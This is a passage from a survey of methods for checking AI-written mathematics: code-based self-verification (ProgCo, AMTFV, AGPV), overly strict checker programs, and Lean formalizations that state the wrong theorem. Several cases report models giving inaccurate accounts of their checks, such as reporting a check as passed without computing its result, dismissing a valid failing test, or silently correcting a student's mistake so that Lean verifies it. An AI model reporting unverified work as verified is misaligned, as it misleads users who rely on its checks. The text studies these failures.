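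The other is preference training, which gives a model pairs of solutions and makes it more likely to produce the better one. The better solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. GPT-4.1 then made the worse ones by rewriting passages of the same solutions so that they skipped steps and relied on the code's output. Both solutions in a pair reached the right answer, so the training could not reward a model just for being correct.

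| Version of GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Comparisons won | Reference steps missing | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.6% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 88.6 |
| With tools | 27.0% | 45.6% | 49.9% | 85.9 |
| With tools and the added sentence | 25.1% | 52.7% | 49.4% | 82.9 |
| With tools after preference training | 27.6% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 83.3 |

The added sentence improved the win rate but barely changed the share of missing steps. It also reduced the number of right answers by 19 out of 1,000, which erased most of the gain from the tools. Preference training improved both the win rate and the share of missing steps more and kept the gain in accuracy, but it requires access to the model's training and about 600 problems with worked solutions. The step score fell further under both remedies, so either the solutions contained more wrong steps or this measure is too unreliable to show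 an improvement.

The training may also have taught the model to avoid certain wording. The instructions for writing the worse solutions suggested phrases such as "a straightforward numerical check shows that", and a judge may prefer a solution without them even if its argument is no more complete. The 3.3-point drop in missing steps suggests that more than the wording changed. But GPT-4.1 ran code on only about a quarter of the problems, so the result may not hold for a model that runs code on nearly all of them.

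### When a computation is enough

An argument can sometimes reduce a problem with infinitely many cases to finitely many that a program can check completely. One problem in the study asks for all sets of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. For example, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions", which is true, but the search doesn't rule out solutions with numbers larger than those it checked.

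One line of algebra supplies the missing justification. If the set starts at n, the two added products sum to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can therefore be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. That leaves six sets with 15 possible pairings each, and a script can check all 90 cases. Gemini had written down the equation n² − 3n − 18 = 0 for one of the pairings but did not use it to bound n.

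In another problem, a chess piece on a 7 × 7 board can move one cell sideways or diagonally, but not straight up or down. It starts in a corner and has to visit as many cells as possible without repeating one. The right answer is 43. A computer search can show that 43 is possible by finding such a path, but showing that 44 is impossible requires an argument, and o4-mini only asserted that a sharper count would provide one.

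It had already stated the necessary fact that every move changes the column by one. The piece therefore alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 cells, so the piece can visit at most 22 cells in the odd columns, or 43 altogether.

The search for the minimum of S likewise showed that S can equal 2/3, but not that it can't go lower. Dividing the whole region into small boxes and calculating a guaranteed lower bound for S in each could have come close to proving the second part, for instance by showing that S never falls below 0.666. Random sampling can't guarantee such a bound, however many points it uses. A formula guessed from small cases, like GPT-5.5's for the knots, also isn't guaranteed to hold for larger ones.

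Whether the missing justification matters depends on what the answer is for. An engineer who needs the minimum of a smooth function to two decimal places can reasonably rely on a dense search, but a mathematician building a theorem on the result cannot, because a single exception would make the theorem false.

A missing argument can also lead to a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports GPT-5.2 Pro's results on very hard problems with checkable answers. The model's solutions to two problems by the combinatorialist Jay Pantone were valid, although both used numerical shortcuts Pantone had not intended. One contributor, whose problem remained unsolved, thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The contributor had to prove that step in the original research, and thinks a model that tried to do so might realise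 that the truth is more subtle.

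## Agents that check their own competition answers

Many competition answers are easier to check than to find. Several systems therefore make the agent test its own answer, for instance by substituting a root back into the equation, and try again if the test fails. This can catch silent failures, but the agent may also abandon a correct answer if the test wrongly rejects it.

### Putting the answer back into the problem

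Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, added a request to the prompt for GPT-4 to verify its answer with code. One problem asks for the smallest positive whole number x with 100,000,000/x⁴ < 1. Without the request, the model calculated the fourth root, 100, and gave that as its answer. With the request, the model tested 100, got False because the quotient is exactly 1, and corrected its answer to 101.

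Asking the model to verify its answers with code raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 69.7% to 73.5%. When it had to verify them in prose instead, its accuracy was 69.3%, slightly lower than with no verification.

Each check ends in one of three verdicts: True, False or Uncertain. Answers with the verdict True were right 95.9% of the time. After a False verdict, the model is supposed to solve the problem again. If it finds no good way to check an answer, it gives the verdict Uncertain and submits the answer anyway.

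The model can also reject a correct test result. In one problem, it had to find the angle ABC from the coordinates of three points. The correct answer is 120°, but in one attempt the model used the direction from A to B instead of from B to A and got 60°. A test using the third side of the triangle returned False. The model dismissed the test as faulty and kept 60°.

In another attempt at the same problem, the model found 120° and its test returned True. But the test only substituted the angle back into the formula that had produced it, so it would also have passed the 60° from the first attempt.

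Zhou and colleagues also used the verdicts to weight votes among several solutions. A solution's vote counts as 1 if its verdict is True, 0.5 if it is Uncertain and 0.2 if it is False. In their example, the task is to find the 39th decimal digit of 1/19, which is 2. Six of ten solutions give 5 and four give 2, so a simple majority would be wrong. But most of the six have the verdict False and most of the four have True, so the weighted vote favours 2 by 3.5 to 2.3. With 16 solutions per problem, a simple vote among verified solutions reached 83.5% on MATH, and weighting the votes raised this to 84.3%.

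In *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a checking program from the problem text alone, which keeps the test more separate from the solution. In one problem, the task is to find the original price of a book that costs $19.50 after a 25% discount. The program subtracts 25% from the proposed price and compares the result with $19.50.

By default, the model works through this program line by line and writes down what it would return, with the proposed solution in view, instead of running it on a computer. This lets the program contain steps that are not exactly defined, but the model can get the arithmetic wrong or follow the solution it is supposed to test. On 500 MATH problems, ProgCo raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.2% to 44.2% and GPT-4o's from 77.2% to 80.0%. Letting the models pass difficult calculations to Python added only two correct answers for GPT-3.5 and six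 for GPT-4o.

ProgCo also includes a step to limit overcorrection, in which an agent replaces a right answer with a wrong one after a false alarm. When a revision changes the answer, the model compares the old and new solutions, notes where they differ, and uses these notes to solve the problem again. Of the right answers to school problems that the check had flagged, GPT-3.5 changed 15.4% to wrong ones, compared with 35.2% without the comparison step.

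### Deciding what to check before computing it

A model that writes a checking program has to decide what to check and how to program it at the same time. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AMTFV*, separate these tasks. Their system, published in July 2026, works in four steps:

1. A verification agent states what must be true if the candidate answer is right. It writes a request that gives the context (such as which letters are variables), the object to examine, and the result it needs, such as a simplified expression or a count.
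2. The agent pauses while a toolbox agent turns the request into a call to SymPy or another Python tool, which computes the result exactly.
3. The verification agent reads the result and accepts or rejects the candidate.
4. If it rejects the candidate, another agent revises the answer. If the revised answer is the same as before, the system revises the check instead.

The cycle runs at most three times. In one example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, and Kevin buys five chocolate bars. The candidate for the total price is 8c + 6. The verification agent asks the toolbox to simplify

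c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6).

The result is c, but a correct candidate would give 0 for every price, so this one fails. The right total is 9c + 6, and the candidate is short by the price of one chocolate bar.

An error made in both the solution and the request would still pass the check. If the model had misread Kevin's five bars as four in both, 8c + 6 would have passed.

A harder problem shows why exact computation matters. The task is to add up the fractional parts of aⁿ/97 for all 9,216 pairs of whole numbers a and n from 1 to 96, then round the total. The initial solution assumed that for each n, the remainders of aⁿ on division by 97 add up to 1 + 2 + … + 96 = 4,656, which gives an answer of 4,608. The correct answer is 4,529.

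The assumption fails for only three of the 96 exponents, n = 32, 64 and 96, so testing a few small exponents would not have exposed the error. For n = 96, every remainder is 1, and the remainders add up to only 96.

ProgCo wrote a correct checking program for this sum, and running it would have exposed the error. But the model only simulated the run, and reported that 4,608 had passed without giving the total it should have computed. The version of ProgCo with Python wrote a worse program, which tried to calculate aⁿ/97 as a decimal before taking the fractional part. Some of these powers have 191 digits, far more than floating-point numbers can hold, so the model dismissed the calculation as unreliable. It went back to the original argument and also accepted 4,608. AMTFV obtained the exact sum of the remainders, 439,312, divided it by 97 and rejected 4,608.

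Zou and colleagues present this case as a success for AMTFV, so it doesn't indicate how often the older methods fail this way. Their overall results are better evidence.

### When checking makes a strong solver worse

They ran the methods on 170 competition problems with seven model configurations, which gives 1,190 initial answers. Of these, 543 were right and 647 were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

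| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 61 of 647 (9.4%) | 20 of 543 (3.7%) |
| ProgCo with Python | 79 of 647 (12.2%) | 23 of 543 (4.2%) |
| AMTFV | 119 of 647 (18.4%) | 15 of 543 (2.8%) |

AMTFV did best on both counts, but it still left 528 of the 647 wrong answers wrong.

Whether a method helps also depends on how good the solver already is. Let a be the share of initial answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the method corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

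(1 − a) × r − a × s,

which is positive only if a is less than r/(r + s). With the rates in the table, this limit is 72% for ProgCo, 74% for ProgCo with Python and 87% for AMTFV. The rates vary from model to model, so these are not fixed limits. But a strong solver has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose, so even a low rate of overcorrection can outweigh the benefit.

One configuration in the study was this strong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning mode on initially got 151 of the 170 problems right (88.8%), including all 120 from four of the five competition sets. Its score after each method was:

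| Method | Right answers out of 170 |
|---|---|
| No checking | 151 (88.8%) |
| Checklist written by the model | 139 (81.8%) |
| Self-Refine (criticism and revision in prose) | 142 (83.5%) |
| Simple reflection | 143 (84.1%) |
| Reflection on earlier failures | 147 (86.5%) |
| ProgCo | 149 (87.6%) |
| ProgCo with Python | 150 (88.2%) |
| AMTFV | 152 (89.4%) |

All four methods that check in prose lowered the score. The checklist lowered it the most, and nine of its losses came from the four sets on which the model had made no mistakes. With Self-Refine, the strong configuration lost nine right answers, but a weaker solver, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its reasoning mode off, improved from 66 right answers to 91.

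CoT-Tool had the lowest score in the study for the strong configuration, 77.6%. This method solves the problem three times from scratch and takes a majority vote. It doesn't check the initial answer, so its low score is not a case of overcorrection.

AMTFV solved one more problem than no checking, and the two versions of ProgCo solved one and two fewer. Each method ran only once, so these differences don't show whether the methods help or harm a solver at this level. Checking in prose did worse than no checking in every comparison, and by larger margins. Mandatory reflection did much better when the tools returned false results, but every trial in that test contained a fault for the agent to find.

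### Finding the solutions that are missing

Substitution can confirm that an answer meets the conditions of a problem, but many problems require more than that. One from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, comes down to finding the smallest positive whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289. Both 155 and 110 meet the divisibility condition, and 110 is the right answer. In the AMTFV study, the initial answer was 155, and neither version of ProgCo corrected it.

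The same gap appears when a problem asks for all solutions. Suppose an agent solving (x² − 4)(x + 1) = 0 takes x² = 4 to mean x = 2, and so finds only the roots 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation when the agent substitutes them, and no test of these two numbers can reveal that −2 is missing.

This is the main example in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, November 2026), by an overlapping team. Their system, AGPV, checks the argument as well as the answer. It first lists the solution's key claims in the order of the reasoning. If the problem asks for all solutions, a full count or a minimum, the list should also include the claim that nothing is missing. A verification agent then checks the claims one by one, using mathematical tools where necessary, and stops at the first that fails. Another agent redoes the solution from that point,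 and the system updates the list before the next round.

One problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations and reflections counted separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first answered 28. AGPV had a program list every valid arrangement, which gave 56. The program also confirmed the solution's step that the neighbours of 7 are always 1 and 2, so the agent revising the solution could keep that step and look for the mistake elsewhere. It found that the solution had wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1.

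Zou and colleagues tested AGPV on the same 170 problems with four models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, all with reasoning modes off. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%. The next-best method, Self-Refine, reached 50.3% without using tools. AGPV corrected 152 of the 393 wrong answers and made 5 of the 287 right ones wrong.

Separate studies of AMTFV and AGPV both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its reasoning mode off, and the model's baseline score was 38.8% in both. AMTFV raised the score to 57.1% and AGPV raised it to 66.5%. The studies may have used different versions of the model, so the difference is only a rough guide.

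AGPV needs more computation than Self-Refine. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. When checking and correction were limited to 40,000 tokens, Self-Refine scored 59.4% and AGPV scored 54.7%. With a limit of 90,000, AGPV scored 65.9% and Self-Refine scored 61.8%. A larger budget helped AGPV much more than it helped Self-Refine.

It is still unclear whether AGPV would help a strong solver, because none of the four models started with accuracy above 54%. On the 30 problems that all four initially solved, AGPV slightly lowered accuracy.

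### A theorem that depends on its premises

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a pass guarantees a right answer. Let P be the conditions of the problem and c₁, c₂, …, cₙ the key claims. Suppose each claim follows from P and the claims before it. Then all the claims follow from P alone. The proof is by induction. Since c₁ follows from P, c₂ does too, and so on.

A second step covers completeness. If the problem requires all solutions, and one of the claims implies that none is missing, then this requirement also follows from P. In the example with three roots, the claim could be that the complete set of solutions is 2, −2 and −1.

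The logic is sound, but it guarantees a correct answer only if the claims cover everything the problem requires and the verification agent passes only claims that follow. Language models write and judge the claims, so either condition can fail. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AGPV is not a formal proof checker.

If the list contains no claim about completeness, every claim on it can be true even when the answer is missing a solution. When Zou and colleagues removed the instruction to look for omissions, the accuracy of an updated version of DeepSeek Flash fell from 77.1% to 72.4%, a difference of eight problems. The instruction doesn't always work. In a small sample of 12 initial answers to three problems, seven listed some valid values and left out others. AGPV found missing values in five of these in the first round, and only four ended up complete and correct.

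One of these problems shows how the second premise can fail. The task is to find every remainder that ⌊n!/((n + 1)(n + 2))⌋ can leave when divided by 32, where n is any positive whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. The correct answer is all 16 even numbers from 0 to 30. A Qwen model listed only seven of them. AGPV ran a program for n = 1 to 50 and added four more. In the next round, it ran n = 1 to 50 again, found exactly the eleven remainders on the revised list, and accepted the answer.

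The next number, n = 51, leaves a remainder of 28, which was not on the list. Four other remainders were also missing. AGPV was right to check whether the list was complete, but it accepted 50 cases as proof of a claim about infinitely many. The second check used the same range as the first, so it could not correct it.

The published results make it possible to estimate how often the checks were wrong. Since AGPV returned an answer unchanged if it passed the first check, the counts for that check must have been:

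| Initial answer | Passed the first check | Failed the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Right (287) | 267 | 20 |
| Wrong (393) | 87 | 306 |

The first check rejected 7% of the right answers and passed 22% of the wrong ones. After all rounds, 592 answers had passed a check, and 176 of these (30%) were wrong. The theorem rules out a wrong answer when both premises hold, so at least one premise must have been false in each of the 176 cases, unless the grading was wrong.

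A pass was much more reliable in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where 95.9% of the answers with the verdict True were right. Their check is not necessarily better, because the MATH problems were easier for their model, and a pass is more reliable when more of the answers are right to begin with. If a solver were right 10% of the time and AGPV's first check kept the same error rates, only about a third of the answers that passed would be right.

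The other 88 answers never passed a check. When a solution fails the last permitted check, AGPV revises it once more and returns the new version without checking it. Only 18 of the 88 were right (20.5%). If AGPV had withheld these answers, 70.3% of those it returned would have been right instead of 63.8%. Labeling them as unverified could also help users.

### Checkers that refuse valid solutions

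AGPV's first check rejected few correct answers, but the checking programs that models write can be much stricter. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks and tested them on valid and invalid solutions that the models had not seen. The tasks involve calling software functions, using applications and repairing code, rather than mathematics.

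Depending on the model that wrote them, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. The checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of the invalid ones. These tests date from October 2026, so newer models have this weakness too.

A checker that rejects everything also rejects every invalid solution, so the high rejection rates alone don't show that a checker can tell valid solutions from invalid ones. Yin and colleagues analysed the records of nine models and found that checkers that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. To avoid rewarding such checkers, the benchmark adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid solutions rejected, then subtracts 100, so a checker that rejects everything scores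 0.

In one banking task, an agent's checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. The agent had tried to test the checker on a solution of its own, but the test failed because the agent had used up its permitted test runs. Even a successful run would have missed the error, since the agent's solution didn't include the query. The agent submitted the checker without having seen it accept a complete solution.

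Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 checkers to conditions that the task did not impose. Eight of the checkers had not accepted a valid solution in the agent's tests. The other eight had passed their tests, but only on solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary conditions. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. The agent needs to test the checker on a valid solution that differs from the one it assumed when writing the checker.

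If a system revises its answer after each failed check, a checker that rejects everything would send even a correct answer back for revision in every round. Each revision could make the answer wrong, and the final answer would not have passed any check.

The acceptance rates probably don't apply to most competition problems, because a competition problem usually has one final answer, while a software fault can have many valid repairs. The checkers in VerifierBench also did better on narrower tasks, accepting on average 79.2% of valid solutions for function calls, compared with 27.7% for tasks in applications.

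Some mathematical problems do have many valid solutions, such as those that ask for a colouring or tiling. *ComBench* includes 50 olympiad problems of this kind, each with a Python checker that a language model helped to write. Before a checker enters the benchmark, it must accept a known valid construction, and a person inspects whether it is too strict or too lax. An agent working on a new problem has no such construction, but it could test its checker on a smaller version that it can solve completely, much as Padhi first tried each new tool on a solved problem.

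## Lean proofs that establish the wrong statement

A checking program that a language model writes for a single problem can be wrong, like the overly strict checkers in VerifierBench. A proof checker avoids this risk because its rules are fixed. Nearly all the work below uses the proof checker Lean. An agent writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a small core program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds exactly as the code states it.

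The kernel, however, has no access to the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress that it cannot certify that the code states the intended theorem, that the source problem was correct, or that the surrounding software reports the kernel's result correctly. Until Lean version 4.20.0, a bug in that software let the `apply?` command report success for a proof the kernel had not checked. The bug appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model. A wrong statement is harder to prevent than such a bug, because Lean has nothing to compare the statement with.

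### Three versions of one theorem

A standard theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of this theorem. In ordinary notation, for a continuous function f on a set K, they are:

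| Version | Conditions on K | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compact and non-empty | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True and intended |
| B | Compact | The same as in A | False |
| C | Compact and non-empty | For every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial |

All three statements are well-formed, so Lean reads them without an error. B is false for the empty set, which is compact but has no point where f could attain a maximum. The English sentence also omits the condition that the set is nonempty, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version. No agent can prove B, but an agent that fails to find a proof may conclude that the theorem is hard without realizing that the Lean statement is false.

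C differs from A in the order of its quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". In A, a single x has to work for every y. In C, x may change with y, so we can choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y) is always true. This works for any function on any set. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but the conclusion of C still holds there. Lean accepts a very short proof of C, and nothing in its output distinguishes this from a proof of the real theorem. One clue that C is the wrong statement is that its proof never uses compactness or continuity.

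In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that a leading autoformalizer changed the meaning of about 19% of the graduate-level analysis statements it formalized.

### When 2 − 3 equals 0

A translation can also go wrong when every symbol looks right. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and any subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The equation n − 5 = 0 therefore has six solutions, 0 through 5, instead of the usual one. Declaring n as an integer restores the usual meaning.

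Similarly, any number divided by 0 is 0 in Lean, and 7/2 is 3 for natural numbers. Lean needs these rules because a function has to return a value for every input of the declared type. Cases that a mathematician would call undefined therefore produce a number instead of an error.

### Files that compile and say nothing

A file can also pass Lean's checks without stating the theorem at all. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system that has a language model translate the theorems of research papers into Lean and then searches for earlier versions of them. During development, Porto kept adding rules to reject useless files, and each rule let through another kind:

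- The file is empty. In the first run, all five translations were empty files, which compile without an error.
- A definition is a placeholder. One file defined "congruent number" simply as `True`. The term refers to a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides, but under this definition every number qualifies.
- The definition is correct, but the theorem is missing.
- A definition contains `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in Lean code. Porto's system had to tolerate `sorry` because it translated only statements and left their proofs blank.
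- The paper states an equivalence ("if and only if"), but the file contains only one direction.

Porto then read the seven translations that had passed in the main experiment and found three unfaithful. One had a gap in its central definition, one stated only half of an equivalence, and one trivialised the event whose probability the theorem describes. The other four were faithful, but they came from papers that Porto had also used to choose the language model. The sample is too small and too biased to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that many translations can be useless even when a high proportion compile.

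### Defects in the standard benchmarks

Researchers often measure provers, systems that search for Lean proofs, on collections of statements that people or language models have translated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such benchmarks. They got 4,833 warnings on 10,318 problems, and for 398 of these warnings Lean could prove that there was a defect. Many problems occur in several versions, so the totals count some defects more than once. The following figures are for one version of each benchmark:

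| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

A warning does not necessarily indicate an error. The most common kind, with 1,518 cases, means that a statement divides by something the checker could not prove is nonzero. Half of the 398 proven defects come from ProverBench's use of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a file declares the problem itself as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom. In another 79 defects, a counterexample shows that the statement is false.

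If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem defined N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller natural number be a period. No sequence could meet this condition, because 0 is a smaller natural number and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. A prover could therefore derive the conclusion without doing the combinatorics.

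Sometimes the source problem is itself false, so even a perfect translation of it would be false. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 0 and y = 1 solves the equation, but it makes the left side of the formula √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

Defects in formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but solved three and two of the corrected versions. Some translations in ProofNet were too weak, and the provers scored lower on a corrected version. A weak translation can also produce an apparent breakthrough. Harmonic's system Aristotle resolved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean, but the formal statement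 was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Translators that correct what they should check

In these benchmarks, the translator mistranslates a correct statement. When people use Lean to check an argument, the translator can also turn a wrong statement into a correct one.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks proofs students write in ordinary language. The system divides a proof into small steps, translates each into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. It then translates the Lean statement back into English, without access to the student's text, and displays this translation beside the original step. A green mark means Lean has verified the step.

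Twenty-three students from a university linear algebra course used the system in recorded sessions, and experts examined the 137 proofs the students submitted. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%).

One common cause, with 12 cases, was that the translating model corrected the student's mistake. Suppose a student forgets to transpose a matrix and multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can read a false claim such as 2 + 2 = 5, but not a product of incompatible matrices. The model had instructions to preserve the student's mistakes, but it also had to keep revising its code until Lean could read it, which it could only do by putting the transpose back. Lean then verified a step the student had not written. The other main cause was vague wording, which the model sometimes turned into a stronger claim than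 the student had intended.

The translation was unfaithful for only 3.5% of all steps, but this average is misleading because the rate was more than five times as high for incorrect steps, which a verifier is meant to find. If the translation corrects a student's mistake before the check, the step passes and the mistake stays in the proof. When the translation was faithful, the system passed only one incorrect step, which it had not checked because it had classified the step as a known fact.

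The tendency is much stronger in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026). The researchers changed one number or symbol in written proofs and asked seven systems to translate them. When the changed passage could be identified in the output, five of the systems kept the change 6.3% of the time on average and otherwise restored the original. The two systems built specifically to translate proofs kept 41.8% and 26.1% of the changes. One of these two was given a proof containing the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², and it wrote 4 = 2² in its Lean code.

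The set-up probably explains much of the difference from LeanSide. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles, which a false step usually makes impossible. LeanSide first translates each step as a separate statement with its proof left blank, so Lean can accept a false claim if it is well-formed. The edited proofs also came from well-known benchmarks, so some models may have memorized the originals. All seven systems kept the change more often when it was in the theorem than when it was in the proof.

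Revising a formal statement to pass Lean's checks can also change its meaning, even if it was faithful at first. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, had a language model revise its translations in response to Lean's error messages and comments from several judges. In the revisions that the system kept, every new error in meaning came from an attempt to repair types, syntax or the chain of reasoning. The system prioritized progress with Lean, so it sometimes kept such a revision even after a judge had objected.

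### How well automatic judges find the errors

The simplest remedy is to have a language model compare the Lean statement with the original text. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this and several alternatives on more than 2,000 pairs of texts and Lean statements, in many of which they had changed the meaning by fixed rules. They set each method other than type-checking to raise a false alarm on about 3% of the faithful statements:

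| Test | Unfaithful statements detected |
|---|---|
| Does Lean find the statement well-formed? | 11.4% |
| Can a simple automatic search prove it? | 41.2% |
| Does a translation back into English match the original? | 58.9% |
| Does a language model judge it faithful? | 63.3% |
| Do its logical consequences match those of the original? | 89.6% |

The last method is the paper's own. A language model reads the original text and proposes probes, which are statements that should follow from the theorem or imply it. Lean then tests whether each probe has the same relation to the translated statement. For the theorem about maxima, one probe could be that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded above. This follows easily from A, but C doesn't help prove it.

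Mohammad and Sheikh call a translation faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to the intended statement. But A and C are both true theorems, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. The trivial version would therefore count as faithful. Their method can distinguish the two in practice only because Lean's search is simple and stops after 30 seconds. A stronger prover could make the method worse for true statements, although Mohammad and Sheikh expect one to improve their results.

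The probes also target the same kinds of change that produced the test set, which favours the method. But the method seems useful on real errors too. On 384 translations by a language model, its agreement with experts was 0.77 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.58 for the language-model judge and 0.81 between two experts.

It still passed one translation that was false. The original says that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, so if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and the statement is false for monoids. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and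 Sheikh treat the replacement as a difference of convention that doesn't affect what Lean can prove. A separate comparison of the types of object in the two statements flagged it.

Language-model judges perform much better on some benchmarks than on others. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the judge of individual statements missed 9.8% of those that human annotators marked as unfaithful on miniF2F, but 73.3% on ProofNet, which has university-level problems. After all checks and revisions, 81.0% of the ProofNet translations passed, but a final judge rated about one in nine of these as unfaithful. The true share may be higher, because this judge missed 72.1% of unfaithful translations.

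Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the opposite weakness. They asked GPT-5.2 about six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

A judge trained for the task doesn't necessarily do better than a model without special training. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted translation errors into 28 types, including subtraction that stops at 0. They had Claude Sonnet 4 insert such errors into correct translations, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect, classify and correct them. On their own test set, the model had an F1 score of 0.88 (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, up to a maximum of 1). On ConsistencyCheck, a set of real errors identified by experts, it scored 0.596, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.740 without special training.

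The drop looks worse than it is, because about three quarters of the statements in the first set are wrong and only about a third in the second. Flagging every statement would score about 0.86 on the first set and 0.5 on the second, so the high score is weak evidence that the model can tell good translations from bad ones. On the real errors, the model found 65% of the unfaithful statements, and 45% of its alarms were false. Its training helped more with naming the type of error. On that task it scored 0.71 on its own test set, compared with 0.475 for the best general model.

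### Using Lean only when the statement fits

An imperfect judge can still help decide which of Lean's results to rely on. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first error in a written proof. It divides the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and tries to prove or refute them. Without this division, a strong prover might skip a faulty step. If an argument goes from a to b and from b to c, a proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid.

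Before it uses a Lean result, the system scores how well the statement matches the step:

S = √(P × C) × H.

P is the average score for how well the statement preserves the conditions, C is the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall score for faults such as a reversed implication. A language model assigns these scores from 0 to 1. Version B of the theorem about maxima keeps two of three conditions. If the other scores are perfect, S is √(2/3), or about 0.82, even though the missing condition makes the statement false. Because an average can stay high despite a decisive omission, the system also checks critical parts separately and revises the statement if one of them scores too low.

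The tests used 350 olympiad proofs that GPT-4o had written. The table shows in how many the system either found the exact step with the first error or correctly reported that there was none:

| Method | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole proof, without Lean | 253 (72.3%) | 188 (53.7%) |
| Review of small steps, without Lean | 257 (73.4%) | 249 (71.1%) |
| Lean results with a relaxed faithfulness check | 248 (70.9%) | 248 (70.9%) |
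| Lean results with the full faithfulness check | 285 (81.4%) | 259 (74.0%) |

With the relaxed check, the system performed slightly worse with Lean than when it reviewed the steps without it, presumably because some of the proofs and refutations were about the wrong statements. With the full check, Lean's results helped find 28 more correct answers for GPT-5.4 and 10 more for the smaller Qwen model. For Qwen, most of the improvement over a single judgment came from dividing the proof into steps.

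### Reading the statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues still regard human review as the gold standard. It takes less work than checking a proof by hand, because the reader doesn't need to follow a proof that the kernel has accepted, however long it is. The reader does need to examine the theorem statement and every definition it uses, since a single placeholder can make the theorem meaningless.

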